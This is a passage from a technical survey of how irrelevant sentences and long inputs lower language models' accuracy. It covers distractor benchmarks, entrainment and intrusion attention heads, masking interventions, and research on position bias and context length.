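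Some GSM-NoOp problems are also ambiguous. In one, the task is to find how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. The intended answer is $60 because the donation doesn't change what the items cost, but the wording suggests that the donation matters.

The convention explains much less of the GSM-IC results. If models used the extra number only because they expected every number to matter, telling them that some information may be irrelevant should remove most of the errors, but the instruction recovered only about a quarter of the loss. That expectation also doesn't explain the $96 answer for Maria's soap, which leaves out the 10 months and ignores that a bar lasts two months. In the 20 repeated answers, the model often reached both right and wrong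 answers to the same text, which is further evidence against a fixed interpretation of the task.

The objection is therefore strongest for statements like the one about the kiwis, where a reader might reasonably look for a purpose, and weakest for details like somebody's shoe size. Even where the convention explains an error, the error is still a problem outside school exercises, because ordinary documents and conversations contain many numbers irrelevant to the question.

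### Counting the distractors

GSM-IC adds a single sentence, so it can't show how errors increase with the number of distractors. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure this with a benchmark called GSM-DC. They begin with a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. One path through the graph leads to the answer. They then attach quantities that the answer does not depend on, and turn the whole graph into sentences.

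In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question asks for the number of Meat Markets. The text also gives the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus and defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as a sum of three other quantities, but the solution needs neither. To keep numbers small, Yang and colleagues use only the remainder after dividing by five, so 4 × 4 gives 1 instead of 16.

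Because the graph contains the correct path, a program can check each step of a model's solution. Path accuracy is the share of solutions that use all the necessary quantities and no others. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be correct.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43 per cent with one distractor to 19 per cent with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26 to 2 per cent. These scores are low partly because a solution with one wrong step counts as wrong. Final answers were correct more often, but there were only five possible answers to guess from.

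According to Yang and colleagues, the error rate *E* grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors *m*, with an exponent that depends on the number of steps *r*:

$$E(m;r)\propto m^{\delta(r)}$$

For Grok-3-Beta, they report that δ rises from about 0.11 for two-step problems to 0.49 for five-step problems, which would mean distractors do more harm in longer solutions. The 0.49 is hard to reconcile with their accuracies. If error is the share of solutions that fail on step accuracy, it rose from 57 to 81 per cent between one and fifteen distractors, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would put the error above 200 per cent with fifteen distractors, so the measured falls in accuracy are better evidence than the fitted curve.

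### Training on distractors

Yang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. They varied the number of distractors in the training problems and tested each resulting model on problems with up to 15 steps and on longer ones. The table shows step accuracy in per cent.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | 16–22 steps, no distractors |
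|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 | 17.1 |
| Few | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 | 7.1 |
| Moderate number | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Many | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 | 19.9 |
| Mixture | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 | 15.6 |

The model trained without distractors lost 46 points on the shorter problems when distractors appeared in the test. The model trained with many distractors lost only about 4 and did just as well on clean problems. Training with a few distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems and on all the longer ones.

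Most errors came from choosing the wrong path rather than miscalculating. On problems of up to 15 steps with distractors, 59 per cent of solutions from the model trained without distractors took the wrong path. Another 5 per cent followed the right path but contained a wrong step. Training with distractors reduced these rates to 25 and 1.5 per cent.

During the test, a second model can also score partial solutions, so that a search continues only from the most promising ones. This raised step accuracy on the longer problems from 18.6 to 24.2 per cent for the model trained with many distractors.

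These gains come from one very small model, and the test distractors came from the same generator as those in training. The generated text is also very unlike ordinary writing. For example, one two-step problem in the hardest set places its two useful statements among more than ten others about supermarkets. The experiment therefore can't show whether a larger model trained this way would also ignore an irrelevant sentence like the one about the neighbour's shampoo.

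### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model has more opportunity to notice that a sentence is irrelevant, but also more opportunity to build on it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested this with questions that need almost no reasoning and whose answer is always 2. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits you have, with one to five distractors in between, such as statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code.

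Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one experiment, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning. In the other, they let the model choose the length, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when it reasoned for longer. This happened both when Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning and when the model chose it. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own length and the prompt contained five distractors, accuracy was about 70 per cent for the shortest answers and 30 per cent for the longest. R1 showed no such decline when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, so the length of its answers may have been a result of its confusion and not the cause of its errors.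 OpenAI's o3 stayed above 95 per cent in both experiments, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

The models that got worse often reached the simple answer in their written reasoning, then abandoned it and returned to the distractors. Gema and colleagues point out that trying to use everything in the prompt "may be a desirable behavior", since a model that considers all the information is less likely to miss something important.

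As in GSM-IC, the distractor's topic mattered. Remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. A familiar puzzle could also mislead a model without any added distractor. One prompt includes the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, but the question is how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution, although the answer is 1. When Gema and colleagues asked for a set amount of reasoning, o3 did better on such questions with more distractors, apparently because the distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise.

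### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Gema and colleagues also gave GSM-IC's hardest kinds of irrelevant sentence to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. All three models kept high accuracy, and longer reasoning made little difference. These sentences evidently reduce accuracy less than they did in 2023, at least in these models. But the experiment compared short with long reasoning and did not test the same problems without the irrelevant sentences, so the sentences could still cause a small loss of accuracy.

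The effect also appears in smaller open models. *DAGGER* (2026) reports tests with distractors added to problems from two multilingual collections. On one collection, the score of Qwen2.5-3B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 53.7 to 13.0 per cent. Reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B did much better but still lost 14 to 20 points, and they wrote about five times as much text as the non-reasoning models. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things that, like Maria's neighbour, were related to the subject of the question.

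*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the counting questions from Gema and colleagues. The model's attention to the distractors was far higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Irrelevant details in images can have a similar effect. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models referred to irrelevant parts of a picture more often than the models they were built from, especially in wrong answers.

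This evidence does not settle whether one irrelevant sentence still lowers the accuracy of the leading commercial models of 2026. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) reports that a single irrelevant clause can still make accuracy on school problems collapse, and traces the failure to the stage where a model plans which operations to perform.

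## What an irrelevant sentence does inside the model

Researchers trace how an irrelevant sentence affects a model by using prompts with a one-word answer, because they can follow the logits directly. A wrong answer to a word problem doesn't reveal how the sentence caused it. After "The capital of Germany is", a model should continue with "Berlin". Putting "Computers are useful" in front of this prompt makes words from that sentence more likely to come next and lowers the logit of "Berlin". Experiments on individual attention heads suggest that these two effects are partly separate.

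### Words that gain probability by appearing

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named the first effect contextual entrainment, meaning that a token becomes more probable merely because it appeared earlier in the context. They tested it with questions about simple facts, such as the capitals of countries and the colours of fruits. Before each question they placed a statement of the same kind, a statement of an unrelated kind or a single random word, and compared the logits with those for the question alone. For example, they placed "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh and measured how much the logit of "Ottawa" rose.

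Words that had appeared in the context became more probable in all five models, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. This happened even with a random word such as "Promotion". The probability of such words could grow by a factor of 10 to 100, but it usually started between 0.00001 and 0.001, so a word like "Computers" can still be an unlikely answer after a large increase.

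Induction heads can't fully explain this, because they need a repeated token to activate. The prompt "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is" contains no earlier "Germany is" for them to complete. The meaning of the context also matters. When the model was asked which continent Greece is on, the false statement "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia".

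A statement that doesn't contain the answer can also help the model produce it. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russians speaking Russian came first, its top answers included "Spanish". Irrelevant sentences and random words didn't help, and they slightly lowered the correct token's logit in every model except the instruction-tuned one, which had been trained further to follow instructions.

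### Searching for the heads

Niu and colleagues then looked for the responsible heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a switch that could set its output to zero, and used gradient descent to find the best combination of switches. The search rewarded combinations that increased the correct token's lead over the distracting one, and added a penalty for each head turned off.

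For countries and capitals, the search selected 36 heads. With these heads on, a distracting statement raised the wrong capital's average rank among all possible next tokens from about 1,757 to about 38. With them off, its average rank was about 1,290 with the same kind of statement present. Turning them off reduced the model's accuracy at arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most about 3 per cent.

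However, the intervention did more than cancel the distraction. The correct capital led the wrong one by 10.8 logits without the added statement and by 7.7 with it. With the heads turned off, the lead was 13.2. Because the search selects for a wider lead, it may also have picked heads that have little to do with copying from the context.

### One set of heads or many?

Niu and colleagues repeated the search for 15 kinds of fact and found between 30 and 110 heads for each. The sets overlapped somewhat, but they differed enough that the researchers concluded the heads are specific to a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. If that is right, suppressing entrainment requires a separate search for each relation, which is impractical for documents that contain many kinds of fact.

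Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this by switching off the heads found for one relation while the model answered questions about another. A typical prompt was "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where "Tokyo" competes with "Beijing". They used 19 relations from four families, including object attributes and parts of wholes, and selected 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B for each relation.

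Switching off the heads found for the same relation increased the correct answer's lead over the distractor by an average of 4.72 logits. Switching off heads found for another relation in the same family increased it by 3.16, and switching off heads from a different family increased it by 2.80. Switching off 80 random heads reduced the lead by 0.31. More than half of the effect carried over to unrelated kinds of fact, but it was largest for the relation the heads were found for.

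A single search over a mixture of all the relations worked slightly better than the separate searches. On average, 33 of the 80 heads it selected were also in the set for any one relation, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also stress that 75 of these 80 heads appeared in at least one of the 19 sets, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 63 would be expected to appear in 19 random sets of 80 heads. Stronger evidence is that switching off the heads the separate searches rarely selected had almost no effect.

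Switching off the shared heads also did less damage than switching off the heads for countries and capitals. On ordinary questions without a distractor, the correct answer was among the model's top three candidates 82.9 per cent of the time with all heads on, 84.1 per cent with the shared heads off, and 72.3 per cent with the heads for countries and capitals off. The search for a single relation apparently also selects heads that the model needs to recall facts. Switching off the shared heads did hurt performance on a set of harder tasks, where the model had to learn a mapping from examples in the prompt. The correct answer was among the top ten candidates 61.0 per cent of the time, down from 66.9 per cent.

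Zheng and Shi also tried a gentler method than setting outputs to zero. They replaced the shared heads' outputs at the last position with those from the same question without the distractor. This restored 60 per cent of the lead lost to the distractor.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found a similar division using whole sentences. They put "Paris is part of France" before "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how much this raised the probability of the model repeating the first sentence as its answer. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the sentence's average log-probability per token rose by 2.02, which makes a typical token about 7.5 times as probable.

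Switching off the heads found for the relation in question reduced this rise to 0.05. Liu and Chu also defined a shared set of heads that at least 8 of their 16 searches had selected. This set contained only 2 to 4 per cent of each model's heads, and switching it off reduced the rise to 1.11, or roughly half. Switching off the heads for a single relation removed more of the entrainment, but it also lowered accuracy on questions without context by 6.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the shared heads. With the distracting sentence present, accuracy was 60.7 per cent with all heads on, 62.1 with the heads for the relation off and 64.5 with the shared heads off. Without the sentence it was 77.5 per cent, so even switching off the shared heads recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

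Searches for different relations find different sets of heads, as Niu and colleagues reported, but these results suggest that the sets share a core that works for many kinds of fact. The evidence for this core comes from distractors that resemble the answer, such as the wrong capital city, whereas "Computers are useful" doesn't mention a capital.

### How much support "Berlin" loses

Kukreja and colleagues focused on the second effect, the fall in the correct answer's own logit. They measured how the logit of "Berlin" changed when different sentences came before "The capital of Germany is". The last column below shows the factor by which each change would multiply the odds of "Berlin" if all other logits stayed the same.

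| Text placed first | Change in the logit of "Berlin" | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | 122 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | 6.0 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | 0.07 |

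The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit almost as much as the false statement about Munich. But the harm is smaller than the table suggests, because the logits of competing answers fell too. Across many facts, a short irrelevant statement lowered the correct answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 1.45, but that answer's lead over its strongest competitor shrank by only 0.28. The effect also varies between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, short irrelevant statements raised the correct answer's logit by 0.52 on average, and only longer passages lowered it.

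### Parts that still work

Kukreja and colleagues found no sign that the irrelevant sentence disrupts what the model knows about Germany. At the position of "Germany", the feed-forward blocks added practically the same information associated with the country whether or not the irrelevant sentence was present. They also added words associated with computers at the position of "Computers".

Some heads then copy the irrelevant words to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. To confirm this, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the value vector at one earlier position with that of a different word, while keeping the attention weights fixed. The heads' output shifted towards the new word.

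Other heads, in the middle layers, select a suitable answer when the context contains one. These heads gave only about 0.01 of their attention to unrelated text, compared with 0.19 to 0.27 for a correct answer in a matching sentence. The model therefore still has its information about Germany, and these heads give little attention to the sentence about computers, but "Berlin" loses support anyway.

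### Blocking what heads read, or restoring what they write

Kukreja and colleagues tried to reverse the effect of the irrelevant text by changing the attention heads' behaviour in the middle third of the layers. Blocking every head there from attending to the irrelevant text at the last position raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17. They then let the heads attend to everything, but replaced their outputs at the last position with their outputs for the question alone. This restored between 41 and 90 per cent of the lost logit in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, it restored nothing after long irrelevant passages.

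The two methods differ because the irrelevant sentence can influence a head that doesn't attend to it. The words "capital", "Germany" and "is" come after "Computers are useful", so they can attend to it in the early layers, and their vectors may already have changed by the time the middle layers read them. Blocking only stops the last position from attending directly to the irrelevant text, so the heads still read the altered vectors of the question's words. Restoring the heads' outputs discards everything they computed from those vectors.

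Another test fits this explanation. When Kukreja and colleagues restored everything that the first third of the layers wrote at the last position, they recovered at most 12 per cent of the loss in the same four models. Little of the damage therefore seems to reach the last position in the early layers, so the other words of the question are a likely route.

Restoring outputs is not a practical defence, because it requires running the model a second time without the irrelevant text and also reduces the benefit of useful context. When the text before the question stated the correct answer, restoring outputs removed between 33 and 87 per cent of the gain in the correct answer's logit. This loss is expected, because the method inserts part of the model's answer to the bare question regardless of what the context contains.

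### Intrusion heads

A more selective repair needs to target particular heads. Kukreja and colleagues gave each head *h* an intrusion score, averaged over *N* pairs of prompts with and without irrelevant text:

$$s_{\text{int}}(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n\,\max\left(0,\;D_n^{\text{bare}}-D_n^{\text{irr}}\right)$$

Here $a_n$ is the share of the head's attention from the last position that goes to the irrelevant text. $D_n^{\text{bare}}$ and $D_n^{\text{irr}}$ are the head's direct contributions to the correct answer's logit without and with that text. Suppose a head gives "Computers are useful" 0.3 of its attention, and its contribution to the logit for "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Its score for this pair is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.09. A head scores zero if it gives the sentence no attention or if its contribution to "Berlin" doesn't fall.

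Heads with high scores are called intrusion heads. The score shows only that the attention and the loss of support occur together. To find out where the loss comes from, Kukreja and colleagues split each head's output into the part it reads from the irrelevant text and the part it reads from everywhere else. They did this for twenty high-scoring heads per model, after excluding the strongest retrieval heads. The table shows how the heads' combined contributions changed when a short irrelevant statement came before the question.

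| Model | Correct answer, from irrelevant text | Correct answer, from elsewhere | Irrelevant words, from irrelevant text | Irrelevant words, from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.07 | −0.32 | +2.19 | +0.13 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00 | −0.66 | +1.51 | +0.70 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.04 | −2.91 | +5.22 | +1.86 |

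The information that the attention heads take from "Computers are useful" supports words like "Computers" but hardly affects "Berlin". "Berlin" loses support because the heads contribute less from the rest of the input, mainly the question. A single head can both copy a distractor and weaken the correct answer in this way.

Part of the reason is that attention weights sum to 1. In GPT-2 XL, the irrelevant statement took 0.25 of these heads' attention, including 0.09 from the words that state the relation, such as "capital". In Llama-3.1-8B, the statement took only 0.09, nearly all of it from a marker at the start of the input. The words of the question kept almost all their attention, yet the heads still contributed less to the correct answer. Most of that decrease came from what the heads read at the last position, so lost attention can't fully explain the effect in Llama. Changes to the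 question's own vectors may again be involved.

The decrease in Llama is also small, at 0.06 against a total fall of 1.45 in the correct answer's logit. But a head's direct contribution excludes its effects through later components. When Kukreja and colleagues replaced the outputs of Llama's twenty highest-scoring heads with those from the bare question, they recovered 24 per cent of the loss, compared with 2 per cent for twenty random heads. In GPT-2 XL, the recovery was 93 per cent, so the intrusion heads account for most of the damage there but only a minority of it in Llama.

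None of Llama's twenty highest-scoring intrusion heads is among the 36 entrainment heads for countries and capitals. This proves little on its own, because two random sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average. The two sets differ more clearly in location, with 17 of the 20 intrusion heads but only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads in the last third of the layers. The comparison used the entrainment heads for only one relation, so Zheng and Shi's shared heads might overlap more with the intrusion heads.

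### What masking does to a head

The part of a head's output that comes from the question still supports "Berlin", so switching off the whole head would remove that support along with the distraction. Kukreja and colleagues instead used masking, which hid the irrelevant text from the intrusion heads at the last position but let them read everything else.

Let *P* be what a head writes from the irrelevant text, *U* what it writes from everything else, and *a* the share of its attention on the irrelevant text. Its normal output is

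$$o=P+U$$

Masking sets the scores of the irrelevant tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, their weights become 0. They previously supplied a fraction *a* of the softmax denominator, which now shrinks to 1 − *a* of its former size. Every other weight is therefore divided by 1 − *a*, and the output becomes

$$o_{\text{mask}}=\frac{U}{1-a},\qquad o_{\text{mask}}-o=-P+\frac{a}{1-a}\,U$$

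Masking thus removes what the head copied from the irrelevant sentence and also increases its contribution from the remaining text. If the irrelevant sentence holds a share *a* = 0.3 of the attention, masking it divides the remaining contribution by 0.7, an increase of 43 per cent. The increase is 11 per cent when *a* = 0.1, and the contribution doubles when *a* = 0.5. Suppose that, with *a* = 0.3, the head adds 0.6 to the logit of "Computers" from the irrelevant sentence and 0.7 to the logit of "Berlin" from the question. After masking, it adds nothing to "Computers" from that sentence and 1.0 to "Berlin" from the question.

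The equation assumes that the head's inputs stay the same, but masking several heads in different layers changes the inputs to the later ones. Masking also strengthens everything in *U*, useful or not. In Llama, about half of the increased support for irrelevant words came from positions outside the irrelevant text, and masking amplifies that half.

Kukreja and colleagues tested the two parts of the change separately and together. In GPT-2 XL with long irrelevant passages, removing *P* raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.16, strengthening *U* raised it by 0.14, and doing both raised it by 0.28, making the answer about 32 per cent more probable. The effects were much smaller in the newer models. In Mistral, doing both raised the log-probability by 0.01 to 0.02. In Llama, it made no clear difference after short statements and lowered the log-probability by 0.02 after long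 passages.

When the text before the question contained the answer, hiding that text from the intrusion heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by only 0.007 to 0.024, depending on the model. Hiding it from retrieval heads lowered it by 0.075 to 0.189. The intrusion heads are therefore much less important than retrieval heads for using evidence, which makes a selective mask possible.

### How much accuracy returns

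Kukreja and colleagues used simple factual questions to choose about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1 per cent of the total, in each of four base models (models without instruction tuning). They then masked the same heads on four tests. Two were the mathematics tests GSM-IC and GSM-DC. The third, HotpotQA, asks questions that need two Wikipedia passages, to which the researchers added as many as eight irrelevant paragraphs. The fourth, PubMedQA, asks about a medical abstract, to which they added as many as four irrelevant ones.

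They report recovery, the percentage of the lost accuracy that an intervention restores. On GSM-IC, for example, Llama-3.1-8B solved 64 per cent of the original problems, 47 per cent with an irrelevant sentence added, and 59 per cent with the mask applied as well. The mask restored 12 of the 17 lost points, a recovery of 71 per cent.

| Test | About ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Patch from a clean run |
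|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking twenty heads recovered less than masking ten because the larger set included heads that also retrieve useful evidence. For the last column, Kukreja and colleagues used activation patching. At each step of writing the answer, they replaced the whole vector at the last position with the one from a run without the irrelevant text.

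In Llama-3.1-8B, the patch comes just before the last two of 32 layers, when the model has nearly finished computing its next token, so it inserts most of the undistracted model's answer. This makes the 97.6 per cent less impressive. The patch also requires a clean version of the prompt, which could simply be used instead. The figure is useful mainly as a reference point for the mask, which needs no second run.

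The mask's average recovery of 57 per cent should also be treated with some caution. The GSM-IC figure rests on only two models. For PubMedQA, an appendix to the paper gives a recovery of 45.3 per cent instead of 63.3, which would lower the overall mean to about 52. The results also vary a lot between conditions. On HotpotQA, the mask left Llama's accuracy at 44 per cent with four irrelevant paragraphs but raised it from 22 to 56 per cent with six. On PubMedQA, one added abstract happened to raise Pythia's accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent, and the mask lowered it to 57.

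The biggest practical obstacle to using the mask is knowing which text to hide. Kukreja and colleagues also tried prompts that contained both an irrelevant passage and a sentence with the answer. Hiding all of this context from the intrusion heads made the correct answer less probable in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. A system that could reliably identify the irrelevant passage could hide only that passage, but it could also delete it from the prompt.

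### Instruction-tuned and larger models

Instruction-tuned models, which most people use, seem to be less easily distracted than base models. Liu and Chu put a true statement about a different subject before each question. Accuracy fell from 79.4 to 44.7 per cent in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 79.2 to 73.0 per cent in the instruction-tuned version.

It is unclear whether the mask would help the instruction-tuned version. The two versions' heads rank similarly by intrusion score, with a correlation of 0.92. But when Kukreja and colleagues masked ten heads in the instruction-tuned version, the correct answer's logit rose by only 0.006 after short irrelevant statements and fell by 0.017 after long passages. Their accuracy results for this version come from the patch, not the mask.

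They tested only the patch on larger models, checking whether the first token of the answer was correct on GSM-IC. An irrelevant sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B from 57.8 to 40.8 per cent and that of Qwen2.5-72B from 90.0 to 84.0 per cent, and the patch raised both above their original levels. Models of this size therefore still lose accuracy when an irrelevant sentence is added, but the evidence that masking a few heads can prevent this comes from models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

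In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that entrainment weakened with model size when the context made a false claim, but strengthened for random words and words in irrelevant sentences. They compared seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. When the context made a false claim, such as that Munich is Germany's capital, the boost to the false answer shrank from 9.69 logits in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. The boost to a random word, such as "Calculator", grew from 0.82 to 1.97 logits. For words in irrelevant sentences, the fitted trend implies growth of about 50 per cent over the same range. Pythia models showed the same pattern.

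## Long inputs: length or competing statements

A single irrelevant sentence can lower a model's accuracy, and a long input may contain thousands of them. Models become less accurate as their inputs grow, even at lengths far below the maximum their developers state. Researchers disagree about whether added text does harm simply because there is more of it or because some of it competes with the evidence for the model's attention. People who prepare documents for a model would need to remove all unnecessary text if length is the problem, but only the statements that resemble or contradict the evidence if competition is.

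### Evidence in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, tested how the position of evidence affects a model's answers. It gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared in the list. The other passages were the search results that best matched the question without answering it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages.

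| Place of the useful passage | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3 per cent of questions correctly when it received only the useful passage, and 56.1 per cent when it received no passages and had to rely on what it learned in training. It did slightly worse than that when the answer was in the tenth passage. Accuracy rose when random passages replaced the search results, but it was still lowest when the answer was in the middle.

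Liu and colleagues also asked models to look up a random identifier in a list of 300 pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo's long-context version scored 45.6 per cent when the pair was in the worst position. The score rose to 100 per cent when the question came before the list as well as after it, which let heads attend to the question while processing the list. Repeating the question hardly changed the results with Wikipedia passages, however.

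These models are now outdated, and the curve has changed shape in later tests. In experiments with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) reports that models generally did best when the evidence was near the end and, in long inputs, often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

### Position bias before training

Chowdhury (2026) argues in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that a transformer favours both ends of a text before training. In an untrained model, queries and keys are random, so on average a head spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones.

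A two-layer model processing three tokens shows the effect. In the first layer, the first position can attend only to itself, the second averages the first two tokens, and the third averages all three. In the second layer, the third position averages the three results. The first token contributes to all three of those results, the second to two, and the third to one. Their shares of influence on the final vector are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, respectively.

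The residual stream changes this because each position also keeps its earlier content. If half of each new vector comes from the old one and half from attention, the shares become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so the middle token now has the least influence.

For a long text and *H* layers of attention without a residual stream, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at relative position *x*, where 0 is the start of the text and 1 the end:

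$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With two layers, this gives 4.6 for a token 1% of the way through the text, 0.69 for one at 50% and 0.11 for one at 90%. The residual stream adds a separate peak at the last token.

The predicted curve closely matched measurements on an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers and 0.5 billion parameters, run on 2,048-token texts. Removing rotary position embeddings made almost no difference. Training deepened the valley. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training and about 1,000 times after.

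Influence here means how strongly a small change at one position would affect the final vector. Chowdhury does not claim that this measures retrieval accuracy. In the 2023 experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model favoured only the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions favoured both ends. All three have the architectural features that produce the curve, so these features can't determine accuracy on their own. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar theory in which the representation of position also matters. This need not contradict the result for rotary embeddings, which applies only before training.

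### Chroma's test of 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) popularized the term "context rot" for models' loss of accuracy on long inputs. Chroma develops retrieval software, which selects text for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models do better with short, selected inputs. Its researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

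Most of the tests used the hidden-sentence method. The researchers kept the question and the hidden sentence fixed, varied the amount of surrounding text to produce eight input lengths, and placed the sentence at 11 different positions. Accuracy fell as the text grew. Unlike in the 2023 experiments, the sentence's position made no notable difference.

The similarity between question and needle did matter. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, some closer to its wording than others. On short inputs, the better models found even the less similar needles, but they lost accuracy faster on these as the input grew. The softmax formula predicts this faster decline for evidence with a lower score.

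In another test, the researchers asked models for the best writing advice from a college classmate. The needle contained the answer, which was to write every week. The researchers then added distractors that differed from the needle in one detail, such as advice from a professor or the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with input length. When distractors were present, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer.

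The models did better when the researchers had shuffled the sentences around the needle than when those sentences formed a coherent essay. This was unexpected, because a needle should stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma offers no tested explanation.

Another test used 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did better with only the relevant excerpts, about 300 tokens on average, than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes. It replied that the history did not contain the dates, although both were there.

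Chroma attributes the decline in the needle tests to length, because the question and needle stayed the same. But the researchers deliberately wrote needles on a topic common in the surrounding text, such as writing advice in a collection of essays. A longer selection of essays probably contained more writing advice, and therefore more near-matches. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu objects more generally that earlier work varied length and content together, so it could not separate their effects.

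### Longer inputs with nothing to read

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove all competing statements. They took short problems and put up to 30,000 tokens of other text between the necessary information and the question. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU and the programming benchmark HumanEval. A fourth task was to add up three numbers from a list of 50.

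The researchers ran a separate test to check whether the models could still find the information, asking them to repeat it word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays in between, Llama-3.1-8B repeated it perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, yet its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2 per cent.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with spaces. The models did better than with essays, but Llama still lost 48 points on the addition task. Distance from the question does not fully explain the losses, because Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B up to 17 when the spaces came first and the information was right before the question.

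Finally, they masked the added tokens so that the model could not attend to them. The information and the question kept their original positions, up to 30,000 tokens apart, with no visible tokens between them.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no added tokens (%) | Points lost with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no added tokens (%) | Points lost with 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 97.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 34.0 |
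| GSM8K | 86.1 | 19.6 | 64.5 | 15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 21.1 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 7.9 |

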